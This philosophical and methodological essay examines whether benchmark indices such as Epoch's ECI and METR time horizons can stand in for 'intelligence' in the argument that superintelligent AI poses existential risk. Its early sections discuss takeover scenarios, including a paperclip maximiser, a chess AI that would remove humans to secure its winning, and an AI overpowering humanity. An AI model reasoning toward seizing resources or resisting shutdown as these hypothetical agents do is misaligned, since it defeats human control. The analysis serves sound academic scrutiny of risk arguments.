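# Capability indices and task-length metrics as single measures of AI capability in arguments about AI risk

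## The equivocation objection and what a single measure would have to do

A capability index is a single number that researchers compute from an AI model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). A time horizon is also a single number. It is the length of task, measured in minutes or hours of skilled human work, at which a statistical fit predicts that an AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Since 2025, the research institute Epoch AI has published the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the evaluation group METR has published time horizons. People mostly cite these numbers to compare models and track progress, but they also bear on an older philosophical dispute about whether the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity uses the word "intelligence" in one sense or two.

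The argument is older still. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most later versions use Bostrom's terms.

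### The argument and the charge against it

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce this literature to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about human extinction.

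They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so named because it pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point. Bostrom's stock example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole world, people included, into paperclips. The argument needs both premises. A machine beyond human control might still be kind, and a machine with terrible goals might still be easy to switch off. (The singularity claim is stronger than it has to be, since a conclusion about risk follows just as well if the machine merely *could* escape control.)

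Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim concerns an agent like us but more intelligent. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in nearly every field that matters, and Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding good means to an end. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence and find it throughout AI research, for instance in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The concept comes from decision theory, where an agent has a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and picks whatever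 action maximises the expected value of that function, and where nothing requires the agent to revise the function.

If that is right, the argument equivocates. It uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its premises do not jointly support its conclusion. Logic textbooks illustrate this fault with the argument that a feather is light, what is light cannot be dark, and so a feather cannot be dark. Treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence does not solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, while the singularity claim is about general intelligence as a whole.

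The obvious repair is to pick one sense and use it in both premises, and here Müller and Cannon pose a dilemma.

Humans can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and they sometimes revise a goal and act on the revision. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, an agent that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. A defender of orthogonality would have to say that such an agent could not reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the revision. Müller and Cannon answer that all four suggestions conflict with what humans evidently do, so orthogonality needs substantial new support on this reading.

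If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, superhuman systems already exist in chess and Go, and they threaten nobody because they consider only the game. Writers on AI risk imagine a dangerous version, a chess computer that works out that it would win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans around to interfere. That computer is reasoning outside the frame of chess. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame that far would not also ask whether winning at chess matters. They find it arbitrary that, on the standard picture, a vastly improved Go program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never that some things are more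 important than Go.

They consider two assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. The other is that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. They reply that nobody has made the relativism explicit or justified it, and that the assumption about motivation raises hard questions and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They conclude only that there is as yet no sound argument of this form, and they accept that they may have made a mistake and that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very great damage.

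### Häggström's reply

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises require only instrumental intelligence.

Something might prompt the paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can ask this, since a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can. But to answer, it needs a criterion for "better", and because its goal is still paperclips, it will ask which choice leads to more of them. In most situations, that means keeping the goal. The exceptions are bargains, such as when a stronger AI threatens to smash the machine unless it converts to ecosystem preservation, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The machine will then rewrite its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström therefore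 takes the third of the four escape routes that Müller and Cannon list, which is that such agents can reflect on their final goals, sometimes will, and will rarely or never change them as a result.

The same reasoning gives a non-arbitrary account of which thoughts are "accessible" to the Go program. It can entertain the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but it will not accept it, because "utility" for this agent means games won, and in that sense the proposition is false. Greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to accept false propositions (Häggström's example is that the moon consists of green cheese). Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the point more briefly: the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and skill at moral reasoning is not a final goal, so a superintelligence could write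 excellent ethics papers without caring about morality.

This reply seems to answer the charge of equivocation, since both premises can use the word in the same sense, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Whether both premises are true in that sense is a separate question, and the reply leaves at least three problems unresolved.

Häggström calls the first one the Moral Realism Tall Order. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them must act on them, then the paperclip maximiser would reform. Häggström concedes that part of the reply is circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Philosophers contest all three suppositions. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism,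 the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Häggström treats the Tall Order as uncertain, so that it lowers the probability of catastrophe without bringing it to zero. Dung denies that internalism helps at all, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

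Arguments about orthogonality can also confuse what is possible with what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the usual arguments show only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible, while the name "orthogonality" suggests that the two are uncorrelated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the separation of intelligence from motivation, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to aid survival, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. It is unclear how far this applies to machines. Dung notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward that engineers specify, can make the system excellent at maximising almost any reward. Dung takes this as some evidence for orthogonality, but leaves open whether training on just any reward can produce *broad*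 real-world ability.

The last remaining problem has had less attention but matters most for measurement, because it concerns what both premises mean by *levels* of intelligence. Häggström notes in a footnote that intelligence has many dimensions, and that "increasing" it should mean raising an agent on one or more of them without lowering it on any other. That rule ranks only some pairs of agents. If one model writes better code and another is more persuasive, neither is at the higher level. Müller and Cannon also doubt that intelligence lies along a single dimension. They suspect that there is a continuum of notions of intelligence, from strictly instrumental ones, through ones with a wider frame, to unlimited reflection on goals. So even a reader who fully accepts Häggström's reply does not yet know what "any level of intelligence" covers, or where on the continuum loss of control is supposed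 to begin.

### Replacing the word with a number

Defenders of the argument have long been unhappy with the word "intelligence". Armstrong (2013), who defended orthogonality in *General purpose intelligence*, conceded that the word has too many connotations in general use and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term. A more radical remedy is to replace the word with a measured number. Mathematical definitions of intelligence would also fix the meaning, but they tend to rest on quantities that nobody can compute exactly, such as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output). People who wanted a figure for an actual model therefore turned to test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such a figure, with model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single numerical scale.

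For a number to do the work that "intelligence" does in the argument, it would have to meet five requirements:

- It has the same meaning in every premise. If "superintelligent" means a score above 200 on some index, then "any level of intelligence" has to mean any score on that index.
- It reflects one underlying thing. Height in centimetres plus shoe size is a perfectly definite number, and it measures nothing in particular.
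- Its range reaches past human level. A school arithmetic test gives a bright pupil and a professor of mathematics the same full marks.
- Its units support claims about growth. "Progress has doubled in speed" makes sense only if a step from 140 to 150 is as big as a step from 130 to 140.
- It has a link to danger. A chess rating measures a real skill, and no chess rating, however high, implies that a program could resist a shutdown.

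An argument that uses one index throughout cannot equivocate in the way that Müller and Cannon describe, because a score of 200 means the same thing wherever it occurs in the argument. The remaining question is whether the premises are still true, or still interesting, when they are stated in terms of the index. Answering it takes some ideas from measurement theory, most of which psychologists and education researchers developed for testing people.

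### Constructs and validity

A model's general capability is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that people cannot measure directly and must infer from measurements that reflect it imperfectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of large language models. It distinguishes a construct from its indicators, whose errors may come from a confusingly worded question or from the circumstances of the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the construct that people take it to measure.

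Researchers disagree about what it means for a score to reflect a construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the construct must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence warrants the conclusions that people draw from the scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in 1955, defined a construct by its place in a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable results, which they called a nomological network. "Reasoning", for example, gets its meaning partly from its relations to working memory and to tasks such as continuing a number sequence. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models because it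 gives the construct some content without claiming that "reasoning" is a real attribute of the model. For an argument about risk, the inferential question seems at least as pressing, because the argument depends on whether a high score justifies the conclusion that humans could not control the system. A score might be a good measure of something real and still not justify that conclusion.

In practice, researchers look for three kinds of evidence.

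Convergent validity is the degree to which different measurements of the same construct agree. A general ability scale fitted to *Messier* (2026), a corpus of results from AI agents, ranks 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. This agreement is reassuring, but two scales built from similar benchmarks may share blind spots.

Discriminant validity is the degree to which measurements of different constructs differ. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The accuracy ranking on BBQ, which its makers present as a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ may therefore measure reasoning rather than bias. Similarly, a general index labelled "capability" might measure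 something narrower, such as skill at the kinds of question that appear in benchmarks.

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast something that the test did not contain, as a school-leaving exam might forecast university grades. Evidence of predictive validity can conflict with evidence from the pattern of correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked at benchmarks built to resemble paid professional work. These benchmarks did not form a statistically separate group from the academic tests, but several dimensions predicted scores on them modestly better than a single general index did, at least under the linear methods that fitted best. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a score is valid unless they know which test of validity it passed. Zhu also cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and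 only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### Range and units

Human performance is a natural reference point for an argument about *super*intelligence, but an awkward one because, unlike the freezing and boiling points of water used for the Celsius scale, it depends on which humans sat the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that even large international school surveys underrepresent the world's variety in education, which can distort claims that an AI has reached human level.

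Benchmarks also stop separating the best models once those models score close to full marks, which researchers call saturation. The usual remedy is to add harder questions. This gets difficult near the top because, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam*, statistical methods that estimate difficulty from who solved what cannot estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has solved. In Hernández-Orallo's own test, the examiner picks a hidden rule, generates a sequence from it, and estimates difficulty from the amount of search that finding the rule would take. The examiner can therefore write questions beyond any current model and still estimate their difficulty, but only for problems that involve finding a pattern.

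The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions between types of measurement scale in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, from 1 to 10, is ordinal. A mineral at 7 is harder than one at 6, but the gap between 6 and 7 need not equal the gap between 7 and 8. Celsius is an interval scale, so equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in temperature. Its zero is arbitrary, however, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Kelvin has a true zero, which makes it a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" also makes sense.

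One can tell the types apart by asking how far the numbers may change without losing information. On an ordinal scale, any transformation that preserves the order will do. On an interval scale, only those of the form *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero, are allowed, and these leave the relative size of gaps alone:

(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)) / (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) = (*z* − *y*) / (*y* − *x*)

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 120, so progress looks steady. If we square each score and divide by 100, the scores become 100, 121 and 144, and progress appears to speed up because the gaps grow from 21 to 23. If we instead take square roots of the original scores, the gaps shrink from about 0.49 to 0.47, and progress appears to slow down. Both transformations keep the models in the same order. If the scores capture only that order, the three descriptions are equally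 good and there is no fact about whether progress is accelerating.

Some published claims about AI progress need an interval scale. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the rate changing in April 2024. Such a scale may not exist for AI. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes a leaderboard ranking as ordinal, gives an interval-scale capability score only as a hypothetical example, and warns that a single linear scale might not exist if systems excel at some tasks and lag at others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) records a dispute among test theorists, some of whom hold that any order-preserving change to estimated ability scores yields an equally valid model. Lewis (2026),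 in *General capability*, states that there is no good vertical axis for AI capability and that every available measure is of something related to it.

Even with perfect units, a capability score would not by itself show that a system is dangerous. An argument from a score to a catastrophe needs a bridge premise, an added claim that connects the score to something like the power to escape human control. The usual candidate is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with almost any final goal will seek things like self-preservation and resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a strong version of that thesis is needed, and that its leading defences do not establish one. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity by being better than humans in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. If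 so, a model with an unremarkable overall score could be more dangerous than one with a higher score.

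## How many benchmark results are combined into one score

A single score that stands in for "intelligence" in an argument is computed from a table of benchmark results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody ran that model on that benchmark. Evaluators seldom run old models on new benchmarks, and they lose interest in a benchmark once it saturates, which according to Epoch AI tends to happen within one to three years.

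Even when two models have taken the same test, their scores may not show a real difference in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives two examples. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3, released four months apart, would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Averaging each model's available results doesn't work either, because a weak model that took only easy tests would beat a strong one that took only hard tests. An index has to adjust for the difficulty of each test, and the only evidence about difficulty is in the same table of scores.

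### One equation for every cell

The ECI treats every cell as an instance of one equation:

expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every test it takes and that Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between them into a score between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and σ(0) is one half, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The expected score flattens out towards 100% well above that point and towards zero well below it, so the equation accounts for saturation.

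The slope *α* determines how abruptly the expected score rises around the midpoint. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument that is most sensitive at level *D* and, when *α* is large, responds only in a narrow range around that level. The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

On its methodology page, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 140, the gap is 140 − 145.4 = −5.4. On WeirdML, 0.08 × −5.4 is about −0.43, and σ(−0.43) is 0.39, so the model should score 39%. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × −5.4 is about −1.13, which gives 24%. (Epoch AI prints 25%, presumably because it used an unrounded slope.) The same sums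 for two stronger models give:

| Model's ECI | Gap to 145.4 | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −5.4 | 39% | 24% |
| 145 | −0.4 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | +4.6 | 59% | 72% |

A 10-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 48 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with ECI scores near 145 more sharply, and it saturates at a lower ECI.

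### Stitching the benchmarks together

Nobody knows in advance how difficult each benchmark is, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from cases where several models were tested on the same benchmark.

In a made-up example with every slope set to 0.1 for simplicity, an older model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, and a newer model scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one. Under the equation, these scores imply that the older model's capability equals the medium test's difficulty and that the newer model's capability is 10 points higher. The hard test's difficulty is another 10 points above that, which is 20 points above the older model's capability. The older model never took the hard test, but it should score about 12% on it.

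Real data contain many such chains, which give conflicting results, so Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the cells at once. The fit does not use release dates or training costs.

The method can thus rank two models that never took the same test, but only if other models and tests connect them. Each connection assumes that the benchmarks it links measure the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. It makes the assumption to see whether the simplest version of the method would produce anything informative.

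### Choosing a zero and a unit

The made-up case yields only gaps. The two models could be at 0 and 10, or just as well at 130 and 140, because adding the same amount *δ* to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score:

*α*((*C* + *δ*) − (*D* + *δ*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

The size of a point is equally open. Multiply every capability and difficulty by some positive number *k*, divide every slope by *k*, and again nothing changes:

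(*α*/*k*)(*kC* − *kD*) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

More benchmark data would not settle either question, so somebody has to choose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a benchmark for this purpose and gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale the original GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI uses two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two fixed points are enough to convert one scale into the other, as they are for a thermometer. If *S* and *G* are the fitted capabilities of Sonnet and GPT-5, then

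ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *S*) / (*G* − *S*)

The founding study put the June 2024 version of Sonnet at 1.81, GPT-5 at 2.65 and o3 at 2.51 (the last two at their high-effort settings). The formula therefore gives o3 an ECI of 130 + 20 × 0.70/0.84, or about 147, and Epoch AI later listed o3 at 147.06.

An ECI point is one twentieth of the distance between the two commercial models that anchor the scale. The scale has no meaningful zero and no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing in isolation and that it may revisit the anchors. Neither anchor is based on human performance, so no score marks human-level capability or the level at which humans would lose control.

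### How well the equation fits

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published the founding study in December 2025. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had a result on every benchmark. They excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks because it would have too few connections to the rest. That left 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two values fixed using WinoGrande.

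Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps). When a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers used the highest.

Ten-fold cross-validation tested how well the equation predicts scores it was not fitted to. It hides a tenth of the scores, fits the equation to the rest, predicts the hidden ones, and repeats until every score has been hidden once. The predictions accounted for about 86% of the variance in the scores, with a typical error of around 10 percentage points. That is a good result for a method that uses only results on other tests. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, though, because anyone who knows that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, and that FrontierMath is harder than WinoGrande, can already predict much of the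 variation in such a table. An error of 10 points is also large for judging which of two leading models is ahead.

Another formula, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays flat, did just as well (87%), so the data do not show that the S-curve is the right shape. The errors also had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which hints at a second dimension.

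The researchers also worried that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on the study's scale, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the rate they measured. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so they found no statistically significant sign of tuning. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch AI still lists tuning as a weakness of the index and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively.

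The scale is also less reliable at the top, because almost every model does badly on the newest benchmarks. Models' scores on them fall on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the result. The study's researchers think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

### The present version

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index but kept the equation. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The old method estimated the single best-fitting set of values, while the Bayesian method gives each value a probability distribution based on the data. According to Epoch AI, the published ECI is the mean of the distribution for a model's capability. The 90% credible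 interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so if the equation is right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies inside it. Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new version also includes an explicit account of noise. If *μ* is the expected score and *s* is the noise of a particular benchmark at the midpoint, then actual scores scatter around *μ* with

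standard deviation = 2*s*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

This is largest when a model should score 50% and shrinks towards both ends.

A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because a score of 1% or 99% is weak evidence of how far the model is from the benchmark's level. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones. No finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes 100% to 99.9% (and 0% to 0.1%) before fitting. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% corresponds to one only 22 points above. A model's other results will reduce the effect of this choice on its estimate, but Tim H (2026) objected soon after the change that the choice still affects the index, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive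 to how 100% scores are clipped*. The issue should matter more as the best models get more perfect scores.

The change made little difference to the published figures. Models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also gives a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index.

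These probabilities depend on the assumption that capability is a single quantity. The intervals account for noisy and missing scores, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI fits all the models together and each new result can shift other models' scores a little. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points, not 169, when Lee broke its result down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. So an argument that defines superintelligence as an ECI above 200 needs to specify which version of the index it uses.

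### Weights that nobody chose

Item response theory normally uses data on which individual questions each test-taker got right. The ECI uses whole-benchmark averages instead, because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore enters the calculation as one number per model, whether it has about 160 questions or about 16,000, as does MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

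*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that if someone randomly splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them as separate benchmarks, the benchmark's weight roughly doubles, even though the split adds no new questions or model runs.

For example, a model might score 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, both with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The first score corresponds to a capability of 150 and the second to 130, so the best fit by least squares, the method used in the founding study, is 140. If the first benchmark is split in two and the model scores 73% on each half, the best-fitting expected score becomes the average of 73%, 73% and 27%, or about 58%, and the estimated capability rises to 143. The Bayesian version has the same problem because it also treats each benchmark result as one observation.

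Researchers often build several benchmarks for much the same skill. This affects the index much as splitting one benchmark into several would, though there are no reports of anyone doing that to cheat. The founding study's list includes four tests of everyday common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and CommonSenseQA 2) and just one benchmark devoted to hacking, Cybench. The balance reflects what researchers found interesting or easy to test around 2020, rather than a judgement that common sense matters four times as much as hacking.

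A benchmark's influence on a model's score depends on how capable the model is, as well as on how many benchmarks are combined. Near an ECI of 145, one more point of capability raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI affects the estimate more if the two are equally noisy. At 174, the level of Fable 5.2, the equation gives expected scores of over 99% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. One more point of capability then adds 0.05 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 0.7 on WeirdML, so WeirdML affects the estimate more. Saturated benchmarks therefore lose influence automatically, which is a strength of the method. The drawback is that the mix of skills behind a score, which nobody chose, is different at 174 than at 130.

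### Weights set by hand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its Intelligence Index in a much simpler way. It runs models on a fixed set of tests and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October with these weights:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
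| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Anyone can check the combined score by averaging the category scores. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. The average is 26.05, and the published combined score is 26.0.

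The score also depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories for a sixth each, the same model would score about 31. If science counted for half instead, it would score about 22. For comparison, the first- and sixth-ranked models were 8 points apart when version 5 launched.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes, with different weights, for fields such as law and healthcare. Each index weights a capability by how often it appears in real tasks in the field. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of its weight to carrying out office tasks with tools and 25% to business knowledge.

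An average like this also has to change its tests as they saturate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. After it replaced one test with a newer edition and added another, the two models tied at 53. Under version 5, which dropped three tests, added two and revised three more, GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The rise from 53 to 57 is not evidence that the model improved. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each new test. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

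Fixed weights have an advantage for anyone arguing from the score, because a reader who thinks science should count for more can change its weight and recalculate. In the ECI, the judgements about how much each subject counts are spread over dozens of benchmarks and a statistical fit.

### A score defined by human abilities

A third approach starts from a theory of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on human intelligence tests. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual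 processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10%, so a system that reaches the human standard in all ten scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Unlike the ECI, this score has a human reference point, but that point is also its maximum. A system that just matches an educated adult in every domain and one that far surpasses all of humanity would both score 100%, so the score cannot measure degrees of superintelligence.

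Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the domains equally because they wanted to reward breadth, but the theory does not imply that speed is worth as much as mathematics. Adding up the domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend looking at the whole profile as well as the total.

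### What the choice of tests settles in advance

The ECI, as the founding study built it, would not show this kind of amnesia, because none of its 38 benchmarks tests whether a model retains what it learned in an earlier session. The ECI also leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Hearing makes up another tenth of that score, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as a suite that is mainly text-based and in English, with speech tested separately. A model that learned to understand speech perfectly would gain up to 10 points on the *A Definition of AGI* score and none on the Intelligence Index.

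Such choices can decide which model comes first. The ECI gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index launched, Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and Astra was second with 57. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked both behind newer models, with Claude Fable 5.2 first, as it was on the ECI. The indices agree when one model is well ahead, but the order of two close models depends on which tests the builder included, and the scores contain no further fact about which is "really" more intelligent.

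Rules about which benchmarks qualify also affect the combined score. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it needs scores that run from 0 to 1. A skill therefore enters its index only after someone has built a test for that skill and enough models have been scored on it. Artificial Analysis prefers tests that developers cannot train on, and 60% of version 5 of its index is based on private questions or withheld answers. This makes it harder to tune models to the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting many of the questions to judge what they measure.

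The skills that matter most for an argument about losing control of AI might be deception, persuasion or breaking into computer systems, and economic value is a poor guide to which of these to test. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber skills, which includes many benchmarks that the general ECI leaves out. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while its general score barely changed.

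## How METR measures capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizons compare AI models with people rather than with one another, as the ECI does, so a reader can get some idea of what "two hours" means without knowing how any other model scored. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skill in those fields bears more directly on whether an AI could improve itself or escape human control than skill at common-sense questions.

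Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because existing benchmarks saturate quickly and often consist of artificial problems. Some benchmarks are also poorly suited to comparing AI with people. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, were built from problems that the best models of the day got wrong.

### The definition

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a definition that makes clear what a horizon depends on. Take some population of tasks, and let *t* be the time that a skilled human needs for a task. For a given AI, let *p*(*t*) be the probability that it succeeds at a task drawn at random from those of length *t*. If *p*(*t*) falls steadily as tasks get longer, it passes through each success rate only once. The 50% horizon, *H*₅₀, is the length at which it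 passes through one half, and the 80% horizon, *H*₈₀, is the length at which it passes through 0.8:

*p*(*H*₅₀) = 0.5 and *p*(*H*₈₀) = 0.8

A time horizon is defined for a particular set of tasks. An AI's horizon on legal work may be very different from its horizon on METR's software tasks, so "GPT-5's time horizon" always means its horizon on a specific suite of tasks.

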